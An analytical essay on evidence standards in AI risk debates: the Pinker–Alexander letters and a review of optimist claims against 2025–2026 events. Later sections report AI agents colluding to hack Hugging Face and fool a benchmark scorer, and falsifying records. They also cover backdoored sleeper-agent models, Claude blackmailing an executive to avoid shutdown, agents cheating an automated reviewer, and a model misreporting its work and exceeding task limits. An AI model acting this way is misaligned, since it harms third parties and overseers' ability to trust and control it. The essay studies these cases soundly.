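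Many worried people also claim much less than Yudkowsky does. The claim that there is "at least a 5% chance" of catastrophe is not very surprising if experts disagree and the technology is new. An optimist who contradicts it has to be more than 95% sure that catastrophe won't happen, and that needs evidence too.

The burden of proof should also depend on the policy being proposed. Suppose that a disaster would cost $100 billion. A reporting rule that costs companies $50 million a year pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by 0.05 percentage points. A halt that costs $500 billion a year would cost more than the disaster even if the disaster were certain, so only a far worse danger could justify it. Evidence that is strong enough to support the reporting rule can therefore be far too weak to support the halt. Cowen's demand for a solid research record is a reasonable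 answer to Yudkowsky, who wants to shut the industry down, but it would be an unreasonable answer to someone who wanted companies to report accidents.

Asteroids are a useful precedent. After scientists found that one had probably killed the dinosaurs, governments paid for surveys of the sky without waiting for proof of another impact or moving people underground. The surveys showed that the near-term risk was small.

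### How a high bar can keep evidence away

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) turn this thought into a policy argument. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that governments that wait for strong evidence before making any rules may never get it, because companies hold much of it and have no duty to reveal it.

Their first example is Bing Chat, an assistant that Microsoft launched in February 2023 and that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Companies have a legal reason not to write such things down. Casper and colleagues quote advice to businesses that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may help the other side in court "when a lawsuit arises".

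The existing evidence also favours familiar dangers over new ones. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. Those nine successes were weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 10% chance of exploding on each flight would survive nine flights about 39% of the time (0.9^9). The years without a disaster from powerful models that Casado points to are similar evidence. They count against the idea that every such model is very dangerous, but hardly at all against a danger that a more capable model would bring.

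Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to list nutrients on packets is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule produces the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registers of large models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. When they compared governments in February 2025, the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in its laws, and the United Kingdom had only its AI institute.

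This is a better answer to Casado than to Cowen or Andreessen, because Casado wants research on marginal risk and these measures would produce some. It doesn't support Yudkowsky's proposed ban, which is among the most substantive rules possible.

Casper and colleagues are less careful with their other line of attack. They mix unlabelled statements about AI with old ones about tobacco and fossil fuels and ask readers to guess which is which. One is from a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act against smoking without reasonably positive evidence. The uncomfortable likeness shows that an industry can use such phrases to buy time. But innocent people ask for proof in the same words, so the exercise doesn't tell us which kind of case AI is. Casper and colleagues also report that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article that asked for strong evidence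 before drastic rules, didn't disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies. Readers should know that, but it doesn't make the article's argument any weaker.

They also don't hold their own proposals to a very high standard of evidence. They call the cost of registering a model "practically negligible" but give no estimate. The claim is probably true of one form and less obviously true of 15 measures together. They answer the objection that paperwork would lead to heavier rules by saying that it would do so only if the information persuaded lawmakers. Andreessen would say that this is exactly how a slippery slope works. He watched governments and activists press social media companies for ever more restrictions, and he expects the same with AI. Neither side has counted how often reporting rules turn into bans.

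### Critics of both sides

A few critics apply the same standard to everyone. Casper and colleagues quote Narayanan and Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), which calls the idea of estimating the probability of AGI risk meaningless because "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." If that is right, Pope and Belrose's 1%, Alexander's 33% and Cowen's "distant possibility" are all meaningless. Narayanan and Kapoor hold themselves to this standard too, since "AI as Normal Technology" gives no probabilities.

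Their position still doesn't tell a government what to do. They want policymakers to avoid basing commitments on speculative estimates. But if no estimate of the risk means anything, a government can't justify doing nothing by saying the risk is low.

The linguist Emily Bender goes further. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat promises of abundance and prophecies of extinction as two forms of the same hype, which distracts people from the harm that AI products already do. This criticism is even-handed, and it fits Andreessen's essay about as well as Yudkowsky's. But calling the way people talk about AI hype doesn't settle whether future systems will be dangerous, and dismissing that danger also takes evidence.

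A post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence defends high standards of evidence, although its writer is very concerned about extinction. It compares science to a court, which throws out rumours and the impression that a defendant looks shifty, even though both carry some information, because admitting them would convict too many innocent people. Science is slow for similar reasons. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide would warm the Earth, 94 years before the first report of the UN's climate panel. The writer has more sympathy than most worried people for Narayanan and Kapoor's view of extinction probabilities. The writer thinks these standards have a serious chance of getting everyone killed, but also fears that if governments relaxed them, the result would more likely be bans on vaccines than wise laws about AI.

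This is one of several signs that people on the worried side criticise their own. Aschenbrenner calls proposals for a long pause naive and the state of alignment research embarrassing. Byrnes has complained of ad hominem writing on both sides, and the *AI 2027* team paid the critic who found its errors.

Still, these writers apply the standard unevenly. Alexander insisted in 2023 that Cowen do the work to support his belief, but later circulated the *AI 2027* graph that did not come from any model. The writers examined here mostly noticed a missing derivation when they disliked the number. This failing is common, and the optimists share it. Belrose and Pope demanded exact probabilistic reasoning about scheming, then gave their own estimate as 0.1% "or less".

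### What peer review would and wouldn't fix

A referee would have improved most of these essays. They would have checked Belrose's citation of Rohin Shah, asked Casado how the safety of cars is relevant to chatbots, and made Yudkowsky, Pope and Belrose either derive their probabilities or remove them. A competent reader who doesn't already agree could do this without a journal, provided the writer has to answer them before publication.

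Referees could make Carlsmith define his six steps, but they couldn't supply data on how often a superhuman AI seeks power, because none exists. They also share the assumptions of their field, which matters when the dispute is about those assumptions. In other sciences, many reviewed results have failed to replicate. Referees also can't help decide what legislation should follow from a finding, where Cowen and Yudkowsky disagree partly about how to weigh freedom against a given risk.

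Peer review also delays publication. A randomised trial by METR found that the AI tools of early 2025 made experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to test the tools of late 2025, the experiment broke down because programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on rather than risk having to do their usual tasks without AI. If a journal had taken a year to review the first result, it would have published a sound paper about tools that hardly anyone still used.

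## What did the exchange between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander show?

In the autumn of 2026, Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander reviewed each other's views on AI in open letters, without referees and much faster than a journal would have. Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, had questioned AI doomsday scenarios in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, rewrote the drafts of *AI 2027*.

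On 20 September Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate, "anywhere, anytime". Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), published in the online magazine Quillette, and gave four arguments in writing instead. Alexander replied with an open letter on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Pinker answered on 23 November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), which Quillette estimates takes 52 minutes to read, compared with eight for his first letter. Alexander then wrote in his blog's *Open Thread 462* that he didn't feel they had made progress and wasn't sure whether to reply again, because they might have to send each other 10,000-word essays forever.

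### Is intelligence a single quantity?

Pinker complains that pessimists treat intelligence as an amount of power that increases from animals to dull people, then clever people, and finally an all-knowing machine. He thinks that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point AI will pass the human level. He says he needs nothing more philosophical than that. He compares Pinker's argument to a 2017 parody in which Garfinkel and colleagues pretend to prove that no machine can be larger than a human because size has many dimensions. A snake is long but not tall, and some people are tall but thin, yet a cruise ship is obviously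 bigger than a person.

The parody is effective against the claim that the comparison is meaningless, but it doesn't settle what the bigger thing can do. A cruise ship, for example, can't climb stairs. Alexander accepts that AI is currently better than people at many things and worse at others, but expects further progress to fix the weak points too. If an AI's weakest skill is at a fifth of the human level and doubles every year, it will pass the human level in about 2.3 years (log₂ 5). If it levels off at four-fifths, it never will. Alexander is right that nobody has a compelling argument for putting the ceiling at any particular point, such as just below human ability, but that doesn't justify putting it far above human ability either.

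Alexander also offers statistical evidence. Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the common factor g. He says researchers have found similar patterns in rats and other animals. For AI, he cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who he says found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in models' scores on benchmarks ranging from grammar to software engineering.

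A factor here is a hidden quantity that statisticians infer from scores that rise and fall together. If it explains 80% of the variance on a test, its correlation with that test is √0.8, or about 0.89. A model two standard deviations above average on the factor would then have an expected test score 1.79 standard deviations above average, with a typical error of √0.2, or about 0.45, so it would almost certainly beat the average model. If this holds across the benchmarks, today's models differ much more in overall ability than in their particular strengths.

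But a single factor needn't be a single ability. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 17, shoe size, vocabulary and arithmetic skill rise together because they all increase with age. Vocabulary and arithmetic are still different skills, and the pattern doesn't show whether any pupil will surpass the teachers. Size and training data could play the role of age in AI models, and Alexander himself thinks they explain most of the differences between models. The statistic therefore supports his expectation that the next model will be better at nearly everything, but not his expectation that progress will continue past the human level.

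Pinker kept to his view in November. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in the novelist's voice, awards points to both men, including one to Pinker for calling intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir. Pinker's point about observation is also sound, because even a brilliant chemist has to test whether a new compound is toxic. That rules out an all-knowing machine, but people have to experiment too, and a machine that learned more from each experiment than they do could still be dangerous. The need to experiment is a better objection to stories in which an AI conquers the world overnight.

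### Three old predictions

Alexander criticizes Pinker's record of predictions about AI. He says that at each stage since 2019, around the time of GPT-2, Pinker has doubted that AI would become much more intelligent than it already was.

In 2022 Pinker and Alexander took part in a larger argument, by email and on blogs, about whether bigger language models would keep improving. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who sided with Alexander, recalled in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* (2022) that Pinker and three others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. One such blunder was a failure to count the trophies on a table after somebody had put down two and then another. Alexander predicted that later models would get over such mistakes, and he says Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 could do the sum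 in the trophy example.

According to Alexander, Pinker pointed out in 2023 that AI still couldn't work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." This prediction is harder to score than the one about trophies, because a model that improves by the same amount every year isn't improving exponentially but can still become extremely capable.

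Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable large language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of The Decoder's report on his first letter. This makes his doubts about what AI will be able to do less persuasive. It has much less bearing on his view of whether a capable AI would want to harm anyone, which could be right even if he is wrong about AI's abilities.

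### Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate?

According to IT之家, Pinker thinks doomsday scenarios such as the paperclip maximiser confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. Many animals fight for rank, but being good at solving problems doesn't require an interest in rank. This is a good answer to anyone who imagines a clever machine as a tyrant.

Most pessimists' arguments don't depend on a tyrannical AI, however. In *Will AI Kill You?*, the journalist Jesse Singal explains that pessimists have long argued that a machine could kill people without malice. He adds that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were single-mindedly trying to complete a task. The AI also acts without malice in the passage of *AI 2027* that Pinker quotes at the start of his second letter, where it fills the prairies with factories and kills the remaining humans because they are "too much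 of an impediment". A critic of that story has to show that an AI wouldn't have a goal that people obstruct, or that it couldn't remove them, and the absence of a lust for power doesn't show either.

Pinker also argues, in Robbins's summary, that AI depends on chips and electricity that people produce, which is insurance against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand over control of both. This disagreement is more useful than the one about dominance. An AI can't safely kill the workers it needs to keep its data centres running. But that protection lasts only as long as people do the work, and companies have a commercial reason to automate chip factories and power stations. In the *AI 2027* ending, the AI gets into a position to attack without fighting a war. It waits until people believe that alignment is solved, and it has cured most diseases by the time it attacks. Pinker's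 argument therefore holds only if people keep control of essential supplies even when a helpful AI could run them more cheaply.

### Is careful engineering enough?

According to IT之家, Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. The Hugging Face agents are as consistent with his concerns as with Alexander's fears.

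He also admits that he didn't expect AI companies to release products so recklessly, which is a problem for his remedy. Engineers made aeroplanes safe by trial and error, but airlines and manufacturers had to pay for the changes. If AI companies are reckless, they may not use good engineering methods even when these exist. Byrnes made the same point to Pope and Belrose about technical solutions to alignment.

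Robbins mentions oversight and legal liability among Pinker's safeguards. Liability works well for ordinary accidents, but badly when the damage far exceeds what a company can pay. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% chance of doing $100 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 trillion. But the company can't pay more than it is worth, so its expected bill is at most $10 billion, and it would ignore the other 99% of the expected damage. After an extinction, nobody could sue. For the largest dangers, Pinker's case therefore depends on oversight that can stop a company beforehand.

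Pinker thinks talk of doom doesn't help with any of this. The events of September are mixed evidence for that view. In Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, the economics blogger Noah Smith describes how the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warned that AI could destroy humanity, and suddenly appeared on national news. Politicians then called for federal regulation, and Amodei proposed that the companies slow down under supervision. Alarm may have helped create demand for the oversight Pinker wants. The alarm also came shortly before Senator Bernie Sanders began drafting a bill with 20-year prison sentences for people who work on superintelligence, which is closer to what Pinker fears.

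### "Moods with decimal points"

In November Pinker attacked Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone. He cited two, one in five and one in three, and remarked that this makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. Robbins quotes Pinker's description of such numbers as "moods with decimal points" and puts Alexander's current estimate at 25–30%.

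Pinker is right that these numbers seem better supported than they are. Alexander gave 33% in his 2023 reply to Cowen without deriving it, and IT之家 reports that he gave 20% in June 2026. He may have had good reasons to move, but without a derivation, readers can't tell whether he was responding to new evidence or a change in mood. We can check a weather forecaster's calibration by seeing whether it rains on about one in five of the days given a 20% chance, but there is no similar series of outcomes for checking Alexander's estimates of extinction.

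In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites the AI Impacts survey of 1,580 researchers, over half of whom put the risk at 10% or more, to show that people outside the companies are worried too. The survey supports that point, but it can't show that the researchers' estimates are well calibrated.

Still, a rough estimate can be enough to make a decision. Suppose a treaty would remove a tenth of the risk, and its downsides are as bad as a one-percentage-point chance of extinction. If the risk is 20%, the treaty removes 2 points, and if the risk is 33%, it removes 3.3. Either way it is worth signing, so the gap between Alexander's estimates doesn't matter. If the risk is 1%, the treaty removes only 0.1 points and isn't worth signing. Pinker therefore needs to argue that the risk may well be tiny, not just that nobody knows it exactly. When he calls most doom scenarios "preposterous",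 he is himself giving a low estimate without a number.

Pinker is also careless with a date. He says Alexander hasn't dated the extinction, but that *AI 2027* gave 2027, then about six weeks away, as the most likely year. In the *AI 2027* story, a company builds superintelligence in 2027, and the passage Pinker has just quoted puts the killing in mid-2030. The most likely year also needn't be probable. If a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 18% to 2028, 15% to 2029 and smaller amounts to each later year, 2027 is the most likely single year but has an 80% chance of being wrong. Pinker does add that the median forecasts were later.

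### Who broke the rules?

Alexander began complaining about Pinker's conduct before the letters. In a post on X, he said Pinker's main contributions had been to say, or share others saying, that people fear AI only because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that others should laugh them out of the room.

Pinker said the accusation puzzled him. He apologised for any accidental offence, praised Alexander's integrity, and said he had never publicly criticised him or called him "paranoid". He added that attacking an idea isn't the same as attacking a person, which is a good principle. But his denial that he insulted Alexander doesn't cover insults to a whole group, or other people's posts that he shared. Whether Alexander's charge is fair depends on what those posts said.

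People do make the kind of argument Alexander describes. Singal calls it the "weirdo argument" and finds a version in a New York Times column by the computer scientist Cal Newport, who dismissed apocalyptic talk as the way rationalists always discuss AI. Singal, who says he gives money to effective altruist causes, admits that many people in these circles are odd, but objects that their oddness has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Pinker's reputation has no bearing on that question either, yet Alexander brings it up when he imagines making Pinker "squirm" on a stage as Pinker tries to reconcile his words with his status as a public intellectual.

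Alexander calls Pinker's writing on AI "dishonorable" and promises to attack Pinker's honour after dealing with the arguments. He at least attacks what Pinker published rather than how Pinker lives. But he also writes that he didn't propose the debate to seek truth, and jokes that he proposed it because California law forbids duels.

That largely concedes Pinker's case against staged debates. Pinker says they reduce a complicated question to two sides, reward clever insults, and depend on who happens to be in the audience. Malcolm Gladwell opened one debate against him by calling his hair effeminate. Pinker's side won, but he says observers didn't find it edifying. He would rather bet on verifiable predictions than on an audience vote. The written exchange still had some showmanship. Pinker named his second letter after a comic song about nuclear war and headed its opening section with a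 taunt from Alexander's letter. But writing let each man quote the other and link to the evidence, so readers can catch the mistake about 2027.

### The six questions, and the policies

Alexander does well on question 3 of the six-question test, which covers the strongest opposing argument, because he quotes Pinker's objection about intelligence before answering it and raises the problem of uneven abilities himself. He names studies and dated predictions that readers can check. He is weaker at separating findings from forecasts. He labels his theory about animal and artificial neurons as speculative, but he is as sure about GPT-9, which nobody has built, as about GPT-6. He also expects AI to pass the human level "at some point" but gives no date, so readers could not call that forecast wrong in any particular year.

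Pinker does better on question 4, what would change his mind. He has admitted an error about language models, and the verifiable bets he prefers would expose any others. He does worse on question 3, because he attacks the paperclip maximiser and the bleakest paragraph of *AI 2027*, which are easier targets than the worry about agents with badly chosen goals. Both men leave a gap on question 5, because Pinker's safeguards depend on someone imposing them on reckless companies and Alexander's slowdown depends on rival countries keeping their word. Both disclose a personal stake, Pinker by mentioning his earlier book on the subject and Alexander by admitting that he wants satisfaction.

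Robbins notes that both men think AI is dangerous, want governments to regulate it and oppose banning it. But they agree on less than this suggests. By her account, Alexander expects a permanent ban on minds more intelligent than ours if alignment research fails, and he already wants limits on computing power. IT之家 reports that he favours an international agreement to slow AI down. In his open thread he supports Governor Newsom's AI proposals, especially a cap on the speed of automated AI research. Pinker's safeguards would apply at any speed. Enforcing the cap, though, would require independent inspectors who can see what the companies are doing, and Pinker also wants independent oversight.

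## How have the optimist essays' claims fared since?

Pinker has admitted that he underestimated language models. The optimist essayists also made claims that later events can test, and the table covers eight of them, from "AI is easy to control", Andreessen's June 2023 essay and *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. A claim is "supported" if the evidence, mostly from 2025 and 2026, fits it as worded, and "contradicted" if there is a clear counterexample. It is "too vague" if fair readers could disagree about whether the same events support or contradict it.

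| Claim | Writers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent will notice a secret murder plot and make it less likely | Pope and Belrose | Contradicted |
| Resetting an AI's memory stops it adapting to experiments | Pope and Belrose | Contradicted |
| Each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next | Pope and Belrose | Supported |
| AI has no goals | Andreessen | Too vague |
| People control AI | Andreessen | Contradicted |
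| The bad behaviour of AIs is human, not alien | Mechanize's founders | Too vague |
| People rarely catch AIs plotting to kill everyone | Mechanize's founders | Supported |
| Repeated trial and correction can make AIs safer | Mechanize's founders | Supported |

Cautious wording explains part of the result, because the supported claims are about what people can do or what seldom happens, while the contradicted ones allow no exceptions. Choosing other sentences from the same essays would give a different count.

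### The attack on Hugging Face

Several of the verdicts depend on an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

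The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal answers. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right string for any task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed without attacking the company.

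One agent coordinated much of the work by sending hundreds of assignments. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from this agent, directly or through others. Some agents ended their own runs early to gather information for the group. At least one refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a LessWrong discussion of the findings, asked for the name of the agent that refused so that people could honour it.

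Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, had earlier questioned Pope and Belrose's bootstrapping argument.

The investigation had limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, or what happened to its own systems after 13 July. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but it admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

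### Hidden plots and reset memories

Pope and Belrose wrote, in a passage quoted in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, that gradient descent "will notice" an AI's secret plot to kill you and weaken it. Hubinger and colleagues tested a related but harmless case in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour persisted through standard safety training, most strongly in the largest models.

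Hubinger and colleagues planted this behaviour deliberately, so their experiment can't show that plots arise naturally. It still bears on Pope and Belrose's sentence, which is about whether training removes a plot, whatever its origin. The result also fits the mathematics, because a behaviour that never appears in training has almost no effect on the loss.

OpenAI's agents may be an example of the opposite problem. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, two months before the attack. Training evidently had not stopped this. If sharing ways to cheat raised the agents' scores, gradient descent would have strengthened the habit, in keeping with the formula.

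People with access to a model's internals can sometimes find a hidden aim it learned in training. In 2025 Sam Marks, who had commented on Byrnes's post, and colleagues trained a model to pursue such an aim: exploiting known flaws in the systems that rate AI outputs. They asked four teams to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the aim, and the fourth, which had neither, did not. This supports Pope and Belrose's broader view that developers can inspect an AI in ways nobody can inspect a person. However, the teams knew there was something to find, which a developer usually doesn't.

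The claim that memory resets stop an AI adapting to experiments has done worse, because a model doesn't need to remember earlier tests to recognise a new one. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 manage email at a fictional company. It read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. The researchers told it to consider whether the situation was real. Claude blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded it was being tested.

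The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. Still, the effect on a safety test could be large. If a scenario convinced the model one time in five, a lab would measure a blackmail rate of about 16% (0.2 × 55.1% + 0.8 × 6.5%), less than a third of the 55.1% rate when the model believes the situation is real.

The July agents also undermined the claim about resets by keeping notes outside their memories. The agent that started the main message board passed its research to another with the same task and a larger budget, and some projects outlasted the agents that began them. Resetting one agent achieves little while the notes survive. The claim about memory could still hold if agents were isolated more strictly, but their ability to recognise tests would still be a problem.

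### AIs that help to correct AIs

The best evidence for Pope and Belrose's idea that each generation of AI can help control the next is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents tried again, for up to 48 hours in total.

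The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that rises from 60% to 90% on a test of honesty scores 75%, because it gained 30 of a possible 40 points. Each kind of behaviour had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean. This is zero if any result is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving the model on two tests and ignoring a third. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

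The leading method for each of the ten behaviours also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a fair comparison, since the human researchers had one attempt and couldn't revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed noise, the best would still be expected to score about 2.6 standard deviations above average. The unseen tests are therefore better evidence than the comparison with humans.

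In most of the study, a strong AI corrects much weaker ones, which is the reverse of what Pope and Belrose need. A smaller experiment comes closer. In it, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and used around 2,400 training examples to bring it near the released model's alignment scores, though only for the same ten behaviours. That is enough to support a claim about what AIs "can help" with.

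The agents also had to be monitored for cheating. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% (about 38) in which they detected it. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and others hid their use of forbidden test data from the automatic reviewer. The reviewer was itself a copy of Claude Opus 4.8, and the amount of cheating it missed is unknown.

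Chen and colleagues chose behaviours with public tests because an automated researcher's mistakes are harder to catch when success depends on human judgement. When the agents worked towards a single test, their methods didn't carry over to other tests. The study is therefore good evidence about faults that people already know how to measure in several ways.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by the founders of Mechanize, similarly claims that people can make AIs safer "through continuous iteration and adjustment". The mitigation study supports this, but OpenAI's next model showed that newer versions aren't automatically safer. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it over safety concerns. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to exceed the limits of its task without asking (Rai,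 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, citing the Wall Street Journal).

OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra, found a fault and withheld the model. Repeated correction should work this way, so the decision is evidence for the founders as well as against steady progress. The fault arose because the model had become better at finishing difficult jobs instead of giving up early, which is more worrying. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted limits while still letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Customers want persistent agents, so companies will have a commercial reason to accept more of this fault than they should.

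Trial and error can also hurt people outside the trial. Hugging Face took no part in OpenAI's test and learned about the agents' faults when the agents targeted it. The founders compare AI with cars and planes, which became safer partly because crashes showed engineers what to change. That comparison supports their claim about improvement, but it also supports outside rules on how companies run the trials.

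### Goals, control and human faults

Andreessen wrote that AI "doesn’t want, it doesn’t have goals" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). If having a goal means steering towards a result, the July agents had goals, since hundreds of them spent days looking for new routes to a passing score. But he never ruled out that he meant a felt desire. Nobody knows how to check for that, so he could defend the claim this way after any incident.

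In the same passage, which the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes at greater length, Andreessen says that people build, own, use and control AI. The claim about control is easier to check. OpenAI built, owned and launched the July agents, but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, and many joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. Because Andreessen's claim is about AI in general, this one case is enough to contradict it.

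People did keep important advantages over the agents. The agents depended on OpenAI's computers, and many stopped on 12 July when their runs ended. Investigators could also read the agents' written reasoning to find out why they had joined, which isn't possible with human suspects. Belrose had described this sort of advantage. But the agents were also researching ways to falsify those records. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications, all of them tests that were easy to notice.

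Mechanize's founders said that the bad behaviours on Yudkowsky and Soares's list were "distinctly human, not alien". Some of the agents' behaviour in July does sound human. Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, says that the agents pressured each other into making sacrifices "in a very human way" (Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*). When one agent found the message board, its reasoning began "OH MY GOD!" GPT-6.1 Astra's faults also resemble those of an overconfident human worker.

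But Cotra also reports that the agents didn't free-ride, and often helped the group even when this didn't advance their own tasks. Groups of several hundred human strangers seldom cooperate so well. You could call this loyalty, a human trait, or compare it to the way ants cooperate. Neither description can prove the founders wrong, because they never specified what behaviour would count as alien.

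Their claim that people "rarely, if ever, catch such AIs plotting to kill everyone" has held up. Even the July agents were interested in a scorer, and Greenblatt says they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In a typical example of the worst cases, an agent proposed a malicious software change under a misleading description. In September 2026 Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of its new model, Claude Opus 5.5, as "low". Anthropic was judging its own product, but ordinary experience is consistent with that rating, since more than a billion people use AI models each week and most have no trouble with them.

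Rare faults can still be numerous. If a billion people each had one conversation a week, and one conversation in a million went badly wrong, there would be 1,000 serious failures a week. The founders' claim is also about the faults people catch, and the difference between 55.1% and 6.5% in the blackmail experiment is a reason to think that observers see AIs at their best.

### Why each side can claim the same attack

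None of these events settles Pope and Belrose's main conclusion, that "even superhuman AI, will remain much more controllable than humans for the foreseeable future", as a commenter quotes it under *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. The July agents were very good at breaking into computers, but they could not have kept themselves running without OpenAI. They also failed to hide what they were doing, and hardly tried to hide it from people. A system that could keep itself running without its developer and hide its actions would be a different test of the conclusion.

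Good results from weaker systems don't settle the matter either. The pessimist essay *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* predicted in 2023 that developers would control AIs easily below a certain level of ability and have trouble above it. The mitigation study is consistent with that prediction. The essay places the boundary somewhere around human ability and calls it fuzzy, which makes the prediction hard to refute with bad results too, because any AI that proves hard to control could be said to have reached the boundary.

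The attack need not have surprised the optimists, since Mechanize's founders had named reward hacking as one of the most plausible future risks. They had also written that developers get what they train for. An optimist can say this is what happened, because training rewards passing scores and the agents pursued them. A pessimist can say OpenAI wanted agents that solved problems honestly, but got agents that attacked a company in pursuit of a passing score. Both descriptions are accurate, and they differ only over whether "what you train for" means the reward or the developer's intention.

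Even someone who accepts the attack as evidence may not change their mind much. Suppose, for illustration, that such an attack had a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2026 under a pessimist's theory and a 20% chance under an optimist's. The attack should then triple the odds on the pessimist's theory. Someone who gave that theory a 50% chance would move to 75%, but someone who started at 1% would move only to about 3%. To bring that second person to 50%, the attack would have to be 99 times as likely under the pessimist's theory as under the optimist's. The essayists published no such estimates of their own before July, so each side can say it expected something of the kind.

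Learning why the agents misbehaved would do more to test the essays' claims than another incident would. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants outside researchers to answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably remove its causes. The optimists' view would look much better if OpenAI's training had rewarded cheating by accident and correcting the reward ended the behaviour even when the agents thought nobody was watching, whereas the pessimists' view would look much better if the behaviour came back in a subtler form after each correction. Either result would come from systems less capable than those in dispute, but it would test the reasons behind each forecast.

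### Who has changed their mind?

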